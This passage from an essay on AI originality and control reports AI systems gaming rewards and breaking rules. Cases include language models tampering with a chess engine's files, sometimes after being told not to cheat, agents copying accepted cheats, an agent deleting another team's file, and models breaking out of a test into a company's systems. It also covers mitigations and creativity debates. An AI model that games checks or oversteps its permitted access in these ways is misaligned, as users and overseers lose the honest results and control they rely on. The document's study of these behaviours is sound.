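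### What had anyone put in?

Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" holds fairly well for the boat race. The game's makers placed the three targets and made them reappear, and OpenAI used the score to judge the agent. By timing the targets, a patient person could have worked out that circling would score well. Circling followed from the score by OpenAI's rules, which made it what Samuel called a subsidiary intention. But his claim is little reassurance, because circling still defeated OpenAI's purpose in choosing the score.

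The coin is harder for Samuel to explain. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, and nobody gave it a preference for the right-hand end. Samuel could reply that the researchers built that preference into the levels, where going right always led to the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" worked equally well in those levels, so the learning method and the form of the network determined which one the agent learned. Several training runs with different random starts gave the same result, so it was not luck, as AlphaZero's choice between two replies to the Ruy Lopez seems to have been. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, either because it depends on simpler features or because it offers more frequent signs of success.

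It is hard to predict which features those will be. In another of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their mazes.

Brown and Young's larger result gives Samuel some support. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, most of them first with one object and then with another, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, nearly all new to it. The choices were orderly enough that a single score per object correctly predicted, in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, which of the two the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, even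 for features that no longer earned reward, and reversing the order of the stages could change the outcome. With additional agents, Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted these preferences well from the training history alone.

The learned goals therefore resulted from what people had put in, in ways regular enough to study. But Brown and Young had to observe many trained agents to discover the pattern. A designer who supplies the causes of a goal without knowing which goal they will produce has not put that goal in as an intention, which is what Samuel meant.

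### Are these just design errors?

A sceptic can say that both experiments involved ordinary mistakes and show only that poor instructions produce poor results. OpenAI chose a score that doesn't reward finishing the race, and Langosco and colleagues left the coin in one place on purpose. Shah and colleagues call the specification correct in cases like the coin's, but by "specification" they mean only the reward. This report, like Krakovna and colleagues, also counts the training levels as part of the specification, so the coin's fixed position was a flaw in it too.

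The sceptic is right about responsibility, since neither agent rebelled against anyone, but that doesn't mean care would have been enough. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. In one of their examples, the researcher Krcah was already looking for the flaw. He bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, but some grew into tall towers instead. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some creatures grew a long pole with a heavy head and toppled over, which swung that block into the air and improved their scores nearly tenfold.

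*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* also gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble. It calls a stand-in reward hackable if it ranks any policy (a rule for choosing actions) above one that is better by the true reward. If a program can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, an imperfect stand-in is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. A designer who has closed every known loophole therefore cannot assume that none remain. But the theorem does not show that training will find the bad policy or that the loss will be large, and safe pairs of rewards do exist when the choice of policies is limited. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further than the theorem when it calls the tendency to exploit flawed stand-ins inevitable.

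For the coin, careful programmers would have had to notice the one thing that stayed the same across 100,000 levels that differed in many other ways. Even training that contains the necessary information may not be enough. In a small game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns reward for eating apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. During training it ate some apples and never earned reward for picking up a shield. When it was then tested in episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Training in episodes of 100 steps, which gave the monsters time to disappear, fixed the problem.

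### Training on the levels where the goals part

The natural remedy for the coin problem is more varied training, but the designer may not know what to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a method that uses an algorithm to find the revealing levels. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets on a level and the most it could have got. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training aims to minimise the largest regret, while an adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent's regret is high.

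Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 mazes and elsewhere in the hundredth, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and one that always finds the cheese averages 1. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce the agent that goes to the corner. An adversary would repeatedly choose the hundredth maze, because there the corner-seeking agent's regret, the gap between the best possible reward and its own, is 1, while the cheese-finding agent's is 0.

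Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this in general. An agent with the wrong goal can pass as good enough if the revealing levels' share of the training mix is no larger than the margin of error that training tolerates. By contrast, if an agent's worst-case regret is within a given margin of the lowest possible, its average falls short of the best average by no more than that margin, whatever mix of the permitted levels it meets later.

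Their experiments used three maze games. For ordinary training to work, revealing levels had to make up about 10% of the mix in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun doesn't apply to every game. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the levels were revealing. The best method, which also edited levels to make new ones, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

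That method used a separate program to calculate the highest possible reward for each level, an advantage designers rarely have. When the method had to estimate that reward from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. An adversary that can only replay levels also can't help if no revealing level appears.

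*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read much more easily than a large network. The agent reliably reached a goal in the corner of a small grid with lava in it. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid the lava, so the researchers could see the fault before they moved the goal.

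### Closing the loopholes in a reward

Minimax regret would not have corrected the boat's behavior. The method assumes that the reward is right on the revealing levels, but by the CoastRunners score, a boat that finishes the race has more regret than the one that didn't. In 2016 Clark and Amodei proposed learning from human demonstrations, human feedback, or experience of many similar games. Human feedback can also be exploited, however. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.

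Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested penalties for known exploits. A cleaning robot moves around a grid with four patches of dirt and a bin, and a sensor counts the squares that look clean. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. With the sensor as its only guide to cleanliness, the robot delivered nothing. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still in hand. For this simple world, an exact equation holds:

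sensor's gain = dirt delivered + penalised acts

The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. By the equation, its sensor gain of 3 came from 2 deliveries and 1 penalised act, so it must have finished still holding a third patch. Osei's claim to have eliminated the gaming is therefore a little too strong. The robot had also trained on demonstrations of honest cleaning, which may explain some of the improvement. Most importantly, the penalty worked because Osei could name both exploits in advance.

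Penalties have also reduced cheating by language models that could pass a programming task by tampering with its files. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), raising the penalty cut the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one unfamiliar set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another. Tampering was easy to detect because it changed a file, and a simple comparison could reveal the change. The boat in the lagoon changed no files, so a similar check would not have caught it.

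When designers don't know what loopholes exist, they can have a program search for them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a separate agent to search a language model's training environments for loopholes. The developers closed the ones it found and repeated the search until it found no more. This is good evidence that no loopholes remain that this agent could find, but a newly trained one might find others, as happened with KataGo.

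## Language models told to win, 2025 and 2026

The program playing CoastRunners learned only from the score, and nothing in its training indicated that people enter races to finish them. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions, so people can give it a goal in words. Its training text also contains much of what people have written about such goals, including the rules of chess and complaints about players who break them.

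A language model may also be able to act outside the game. The hide-and-seek players could exploit flaws in their simulator only through moves in the game, but a model that can run commands on a computer can open the game program's files.

### The chess experiment

Palisade Research, a California group that studies the risk of losing control of AI, tested what models do with this freedom. Bondarenko and colleagues reported the results in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). They asked language models to play Black and win against Stockfish, which none of the models could beat at chess. In the prompt, they told the models that the task was to win against a powerful chess engine, explained how to submit moves, and suggested looking around first.

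The first version of the study covered seven models. Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, quotes a news report that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. The other five (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) did not try unless the researchers gave them hints.

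A revised version from August 2025 added OpenAI's newer model, o3. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 tampered in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The revised rate for o1-preview was 36%, based on 123 runs, which is fewer than the "hundreds" of trials per model given in the news report.

Klein describes three main forms of tampering in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article for Chess.com. Models got their moves from a second copy of Stockfish, replaced the opponent, or rewrote the stored position in their own favour. Klein, a chess master, noticed that one of the rewritten positions, if the paper prints it correctly, was a draw because White could take Black's queen.

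GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never tampered with the game under the standard prompt. They tampered more than two-thirds of the time when the researchers told them that their opponent, Stockfish, was exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion".

Ward notes that all the results come from a single task and that the judges who classified the runs disagreed about as many as a quarter of them. Ward also notes that o1 and o3-mini had more technical failures than the other models, so it is unclear whether they declined to tamper or never got far enough to try.

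### A loose instruction and an unbeatable opponent

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to the word "cheating". Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* quotes him as saying that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating for using the moves available. David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that AI is "extremely literal" and that people need to state the rules exactly.

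This view has some merit. Editing a game file is not always cheating, since a programmer might do it to see how Stockfish plays a lost position. The prompt invited the models to look around, forbade nothing and did not mention a tournament. Because no model could beat Stockfish at chess, the task could also be read as a puzzle to solve by means other than playing chess.

Palisade's researchers replied that the rules of chess are well known and that most models did not tamper when they received the same prompt. They had also tried other wordings, including one without the suggestion to look around. To the objection that most people would cheat too, given the chance, they answered that they "would like AIs to be trustworthy". That answer assumes that the models cheated, which Bergstrom disputed. The comparison between models is a better reply, though some of the weaker ones may have failed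 to find a way to tamper.

Forbidding the tampering is a more direct test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small study connected with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reran the chess task with different sentences added to the prompt. Another language model judged the runs.

| Added to the prompt | o3 tried to tamper | o3 only planned or hinted at it | o1-preview tried to tamper | o1-preview only planned or hinted at it |
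|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Win at all costs | 76% | 22% | 41% | 39% |
| Don't cheat | 12% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Don't modify the board | 25% | 40% | 4% | 13% |
| Don't manipulate the environment | 16% | 39% | 2% | 2% |

The critics' explanation, that the instruction was too loose, works well for o1-preview, which stopped completely when the prompt told it not to cheat. It also accounts for most of what o3 did. But it cannot explain the 12% of runs in which o3 still tried to tamper after a plain request not to cheat.

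A model facing an unbeatable opponent can play on and lose, so it is not forced to tamper. In the rerun, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 never tampered under the standard prompt. Even when told to win at all costs, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to, in 4% of runs. However, Ward says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did tamper under the standard prompt in Palisade's revised study.

Prompts had a similar effect on a larger group of models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

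### New strategies within the rules

Language models played ordinary chess badly in 2025, so they had little chance to show originality in it. Klein describes a game in which a national master followed ChatGPT's advice on every move against a Chess.com bot, with unimpressive results.

Games in which a model writes a program to play for it provide better evidence. In the Core War experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a language model wrote programs that nobody had specified, and they beat human-written programs within the rules. But their success was partly due to the procedure that selected them. The wins also do not show that the ideas were new to Core War players, so the case for originality is weaker than it is for move 37.

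### Cheating rates in December 2026

Developers have since replaced the models in the chess study. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes cheating rates for 20 newer models. These rates measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, so they are not directly comparable with those for an unwinnable game of chess.

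*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

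OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's models varied widely, from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models can therefore become more capable without cheating often.

The low rates are averages, so they may hide higher rates in particular scenarios. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8%. Harder tasks may bring out more cheating, since *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

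The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on difficult problems, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models in the cybersecurity tests, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, had clear rules but did some things that were explicitly forbidden.

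### How cheating spreads between agents

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that could see one another's work. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to bypass the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if they could not complete a task as specified. This design avoids both main objections to the chess study, because the rule was explicit and the agents could report failure instead of cheating.

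Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

After a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The "accepted" label was part of the reason, since in one experiment 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents could also learn a working method from the record, which may be why rejection gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172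 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. A single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings, but a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

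These figures describe one model more than AI agents in general. About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, including all in the networks. With gpt-5.6-terra, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are weak evidence of how often one would arise in normal use. Cheats can also arise without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and others learned to exploit it from a shared library of accepted proofs.

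### The developer's intention and the user's

Samuel both built his checkers program and told it what to do. With a language model, the developer and the user are usually different people. OpenAI trained o3, and Palisade told it to win at chess. A developer has intentions about how the model should behave for everyone, while a user has intentions about a single request.

Editing the board can fit the user's intention and violate the developer's. If a programmer wants to test Stockfish in lost positions, a model that edits the board does what both the user and the developer want. If a player wants help cheating in an online tournament, a model that edits the board satisfies the user but probably not the developer. When o3 tampered after a request not to cheat, it violated the user's instruction and the intention of any developer who wants its models to follow such instructions.

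Palisade's researchers set up the game to find out whether models would tamper, so tampering was one of the results they were looking for. The models' only instructions were in the prompt, which asked for a win.

Sometimes the developer is also the user. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face believes the models were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, but Ward cites an analysis of the test's public prompts, which appear to have limited which targets and methods were allowed. If OpenAI used similar prompts, the models went against its intentions as both developer and user.

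### Stating a rule and breaking it

The checkers program served Samuel's goal in ways he had not foreseen, while the boat defeated its designers' goal. Neither program had any statement of the intention apart from its specification. A designer can correct the boat by adding what the reward left out. The o3 model exceeded an intention in a different way, because the user had already included the request not to cheat in the prompt, and its training text included explanations of what cheating at chess means, yet it still tampered in some runs.

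A model's ability to state a rule does not show that it broke the rule knowingly, as a person might. In one run under the original prompt, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". This distinguishes winning from winning fairly, but it also interprets the prompt's wording as permission to win unfairly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes and suggests that models often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

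Other cases look more like deliberate rule-breaking. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on a sorting task that was sometimes impossible. The models often cheated even when the prompt forbade it, and often wrote that they were taking a dishonest route to avoid failure. But Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. Changing the instructions and observing how the behaviour changes gives better evidence of those causes.

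The rerun of the chess task suggests one possible source of the model's tendency to cheat. Heavy training on automatically graded tasks may lead a model to act as though every prompt told it to win by any means, because this raises its average reward. If so, the developer put the tendency in unintentionally, much as Samuel's rule for replacing weak terms led his program to neglect the back row.

By the time of the chess game, o3 had finished training, so the game gave it no reward. In this respect o3 is more like the agent that ran past the coin than like the boat, because it carried a learned tendency into new conditions. The tendency began as specification gaming if cheating had earned reward during training, but is closer to goal misgeneralisation if only honest work had. The chess study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it tested only finished models.

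## Were any of these results original?

Calling a result original implies that it is new, that it is valuable, and that it can't be credited simply to the designer. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests of originality or creativity. These tests emphasise different criteria, so the same move can pass one and fail another.

### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that produces it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem without help is creative in the first sense only.

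The first kind of originality, producing an idea that is new to the program itself, is too easy for most learning programs. If a program starts from random weights, everything it learns is new to it, including that losing pieces is bad. Language models, however, have trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether an idea is new to them.

Historical novelty is easier to check, but its significance depends on how many people have already looked for new strategies. People have played Go for more than 3,000 years, so a good new move is hard to find. Nobody had played hide-and-seek in OpenAI's simulator before, so almost any strategy that worked there would have been new.

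Boden also described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in a new way. Exploratory creativity means finding something new within an accepted way of thinking, which she called a conceptual space. Transformational creativity means changing the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

Many people thought that AI could not achieve the third kind. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Marta Halina (2021) argues that AlphaGo did. Before AlphaGo, professionals believed they were getting close to perfect play, and players had a proverb that the second line from the edge was "the route to defeat". AlphaGo repeatedly crawled along that line and did well.

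Whether this counts as transformation depends on how the space is defined. AlphaGo only explored the space of all legal play, but its games did change the space of play that professionals considered sensible, though much of that change came from the professionals' own study of the games. Move 37 alone is a weaker example than AlphaGo's play as a whole, because players already knew the shoulder hit.

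### Whether the designers can explain it

In the Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci objected in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) that this encourages programmers to build tricks. They proposed a test named after Ada Lovelace, which a program passes, roughly, if its designers cannot explain how it produced its output. According to Vice, the designers must also not have engineered the program to produce that output, and a hardware fluke does not count.

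Whether a program passes the test depends on what it means to account for an output. On a strict reading, a general description of the network, the reward and the training method is enough. Designers can always give one, so every program in the earlier sections fails. Bringsjord himself leans this way. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he agrees that surprising results are not creativity, and says the engineered set-up of machine learning rules creativity out. On this reading, the test can't distinguish move 37 from the boat in the lagoon, because both fail regardless of what the programs did.

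On a more lenient reading, a result passes the test if the designers cannot explain why the program produced it instead of something else. AlphaZero's chess concepts pass, since the researchers could not say exactly what the examples of each concept had in common. The coin agent comes close to passing too, because its designers could see that it had learned to go right but could only suggest why it learned that instead of going to the coin. The lenient test therefore measures how little the designers understand, which is a poor guide to whether the program did anything clever.

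A program that passes the test may also fail it later. With better tools for interpreting neural networks, researchers could one day explain AlphaZero's concepts, which would then no longer count as original even though its moves had not changed. People do not usually judge one another this way. A symphony does not become less original when a biographer works out how the composer came to write it.

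### Insight, understanding and agency

Halina compared AlphaGo with animals that solve unfamiliar problems. In one experiment, food hangs from a perch on a string too long for a bird to pull up in one go. Some ravens solve this at the first attempt by pulling up a length of string, standing on it, and pulling up the next. Psychologists who call this insight often point to the ability to imagine a course of action before taking it and the ability to understand general properties of objects that also apply to other problems.

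Halina finds something like the first ability in AlphaGo's tree search, but not the second. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. Human players can usually adapt to a change like this, but AlphaGo cannot. She concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight found in animals but is still creative in its own way.

Psychologists have learned not to infer insight from a clever result alone. In a 2002 study at Oxford, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Other researchers later found that crows of her species make hooked tools naturally, so she may have been following a routine. Similarly, box surfing may not show that the hide-and-seek players understood tools, since little of what they had learned carried over to other tasks.

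These are good reasons not to credit the programs with general intelligence, but weaker reasons to deny that a result is original. A mathematician who is bad at everything else can still prove a new theorem. General knowledge can even make a result less original, as with the hide-and-seek agents of 2026, whose pretraining had already covered ramps.

Some accounts of originality also require agency, meaning that the maker has its own aims and judges its work by them. Samuel's remark that a machine has no will suggests a similar view. AlphaGo did not choose to play Go, and it could not have rejected move 37 as ugly. This is a reason not to praise AlphaGo as one would a person, but it does not affect whether the move was new or good.

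### Inventing a game as deep as Go

Hassabis set a much higher standard in March 2026. He called move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, but wrote that true original invention would require a system to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. He also credited AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that writes code, with a "Move 37 moment" for finding a new way to multiply matrices. By his standard, this result also falls short of invention, because people had already set the problem.

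None of the programs in the earlier sections decided what was worth doing, which is the gap Hassabis has identified. Each found a better way to do something people had asked for. The DeepMind program that composes chess puzzles came closest, but it worked within the rules of chess, and its designers defined what made a puzzle good.

Inventing a game like Go is too high a standard for a general test of originality, though. Almost no one has done it, including Lee Sedol. The test would also be slow, because people may need decades of play to find out whether a new game is deep. Self-play could speed this up, since a game in which programs stop improving after an hour is probably shallow, but it could not show whether people would find the game elegant or worth studying.

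### The tests side by side

The table omits three questions whose answers are the same for every case. Each result was new to the program that produced it, no program showed the domain-general understanding that Halina looks for, and none invented a game. The Lovelace column uses the lenient reading. The column on looking ahead extends Halina's first criterion to programs she did not discuss.

| Result | New to history? | Valuable? | Boden's kind | Lovelace Test | Looks ahead before acting? | Best description |
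|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers: reversed signs | Yes, but narrowly | Probably | Exploratory | Fails | Yes | Borderline |
| Backgammon: splitting | No | For two of three rolls | Exploratory | Partly passes | A little | Modestly original |
| Go: move 37 | As far as experts knew | Yes | Exploratory | Partly passes | Yes | Original |
| Chess: AlphaZero's concepts | Probably | Yes | Combinational | Passes | Yes | Probably original |
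| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Probably | Yes, for winning | Combinational | Fails | No | Original, and an exploit |
| Boat: circling | Unclear | Only for the score | Exploratory | Fails | No | Specification gaming |
| Coin: running to the end | No | No | None | Partly passes | No | Unexpected generalisation |

The checkers entry is borderline because Samuel had defined the terms himself. The signs the program chose for them were new, but only because his list was new and nobody could already have known the best signs for it. They were probably useful, since the program went on to play a good middle game, though masters still beat later versions easily.

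Splitting is the reverse case, because earlier generations of players had faced the same choice and made the same play. But TD-Gammon did not learn it from them. A person who had disagreed with the experts in 1992 on the basis of independent analysis would have earned a reputation as an original player, even after somebody pointed out the precedent.

Move 37 only partly passes the Lovelace Test because the program's design explains only part of how it chose the move. The design shows how a search could reach a move with a very low prior, but not what the value network had learned that led it to rate the resulting positions highly.

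Box surfing and circling in the lagoon are the hardest pair to separate. Both surprised the researchers, earned reward, and depended on something the designers had overlooked. They differ in value, because box surfing helped the seekers find the hiders, which was the point of their game, while circling defeated the point of a race. A player who only wanted a record score might still consider the circling a small discovery. Anyone judging originality therefore has to say whose purpose the result served. The judgement is not arbitrary, because others can check whether the behaviour served that purpose.

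The coin agent is easier to judge. Although the test levels were new, it ran to the right just as it had throughout training, so there is hardly any originality to credit.

### Does the credit belong to the designer?

A person can deny that any of these results is original without disputing how good they were. In *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, Robert Marks grants that programs can surprise him but says that their answers "always result from their programming". The full argument is that a program's behaviour follows from its specification, people wrote the specification, and those people therefore deserve the credit for whatever the program finds.

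The first two steps are nearly right. Chance also plays a part, since AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez varied with the random starting point, but chance doesn't deserve the credit. The last step fails because, by the same reasoning, AlphaGo's engineers would have been the best Go players in the world in March 2016, and none of them could have beaten Lee.

Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), a magazine article adapted from the anthology *Computers and Thought*, quotes a well-known researcher without naming him. He agrees that computers do only what people program them to do, calling this "intuitively obvious, indubitably true", but says that none of the usual conclusions follow from it. He argues that people also think and create because of a program, which their biology supplies and their surroundings then change. A learning machine similarly examines its own performance,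 diagnoses its failures and changes itself. A programmer can write general rules for doing this without understanding what those rules will lead to after millions of operations.

If a grown child proves a theorem, a full explanation of how it happened includes the evolution of the human brain, the parents who raised the child and the teacher who set the exercises. But the theorem is not the teacher's unless the teacher had the idea, or at least led the pupil most of the way to it. By this standard, move 37 does not belong to DeepMind's researchers, who neither had the idea nor steered the program towards it.

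However, the parallel fails in several places. AlphaGo's designers chose its network, search and training method, whereas teachers do not build their pupils' ability to learn. A pupil can also reject the teacher's aims, by giving up Go or by preferring a beautiful loss to a dull win, but AlphaGo could not reject its designers' aims. Evolution is an even worse match for a designer, because it has no aims and so cannot deserve credit for its results. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, set out to make a program that would find better moves than people could, and they succeeded.

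The most important difference between a pupil and AlphaGo is that a pupil can take credit for the work, feel pride in it and answer for its mistakes. Showing that the designers did not think of move 37 therefore does not show that AlphaGo deserves praise. Perhaps nobody does, just as a bird's wing is an ingenious solution to a hard problem but, on the usual scientific account, has no inventor.

Credit for a discovery is separate from credit for building the program that made it. DeepMind deserves full credit for building AlphaGo but has a weak claim to its discoveries, and such claims get weaker as designers supply less. Samuel has a fair claim to part of what his program found because he wrote the list of features it could use. Some credit for AlphaGo's discoveries also belongs to the people whose games it trained on, though probably not for move 37. AlphaZero trained without human games.

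### Is surprise plus value enough?

At the other extreme, one might call a result original whenever it is new, surprising and valuable, however it came about. Boden defines creative products this way, and Halina notes that AlphaGo easily meets the definition. The definition has the advantage that we can apply it without settling what goes on inside a program or a person.

If creativity requires only surprise and value, lucky accidents count as creative. Suppose a Go position has 250 legal moves and exactly one is both excellent and unexpected. If 1,000 programs each choose a move at random, about four will play it. Those four moves are as surprising and valuable as the same move from a master, but it would be odd to call the four programs creative and the other 996 not, when all of them chose at random.

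The program must also produce the result because it is good. One can test this by changing the position slightly so that the move becomes a mistake. A random program will be as likely to play the move as before, but a program like AlphaGo will usually stop playing it because its search will find that the move leads to worse results. Turing's Manchester program also fails this condition because its replies served no purpose.

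Blind search is harder to exclude. A computer fast enough to follow every line of a game to the end would play the best move because it was the best, and would drop that move if a change in the position made it worse than another. But many people would hesitate to call the computer creative, because checking every possibility requires no ideas.

AlphaGo, by contrast, searched selectively. Halina uses Claude Shannon's distinction between a search that follows every branch and one that chooses which branches to follow. With 250 moves available at each turn, there are 3.9 billion ways to play the next four moves (250⁴), so AlphaGo had to choose, and its networks guided the choice. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* calls the search extensive but not brute. KataGo's network also rates move 37 a natural candidate before any search. The move therefore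 reflects a judgement that a network can learn, and finding it does not require checking billions of lines.

The difference between blind and guided search is one of degree, though. Evolution tries random changes and keeps what works, and most people find its results impressive. Pollack and Blair trained a respectable backgammon player in much the same way. Inventors also test long lists of materials when they have no better idea. Heavy use of trial and error is a reason to be less impressed by the searcher, but the result is just as new. A surprising and valuable result is therefore worth studying, but calling it original also requires some evidence that the program found it by telling good options from bad ones.

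### Who gets the credit for a proof?

By late 2026 the same question had become practical in mathematics and computer science. On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, and their method finds one in time proportional to the network's size without making random choices. The best earlier methods either used randomness or were very slightly slower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified the work. Samuel had credited the programmer, but Khanna, Putterman and Song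 credited a program that other people had built. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), from the same month, credits the same model only with assisting on some proofs and on the writing. Such statements are hard to compare because they rely on each author's judgement of who contributed what. The content of a proof can be better evidence. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, reports that OpenAI raised the known minimum from five to six. Its model adapted an existing idea, measurable colourings, to prove something about all colourings, which nobody had done before. Gasarch had first assumed that the model searched for a larger arrangement of points, since the proof of five had used 1,581 of them.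 In Boden's terms, adapting the idea in this way is at least combinational creativity, and blind search is a poor explanation for it.

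## What control did the programmers keep?

Khanna, Putterman and Song did not think of their algorithm's main ideas, but they kept control of the result because they could check the proof before anyone relied on it. OpenAI's researchers had less control over the agent in the boat race. They chose the score and trained the agent, but the boat still did something they did not want.

For each case, the table shows which of the four powers of control the program's builders or operators kept at the time.

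| Case | Setting the goal | Predicting the behaviour | Explaining it afterwards | Stopping or correcting it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Kept | Moves lost | Mostly kept, through readable weights | Kept |
| TD-Gammon | Kept | Moves lost, strong play expected | Mostly lost | Kept, though errors took years to surface |
| AlphaGo and KataGo | Kept | Moves lost, wins expected until the ring trap | Partly kept | Partly kept, since repairs did not last |
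| AlphaZero | Kept | Moves lost, wins expected | Partly kept | Kept |
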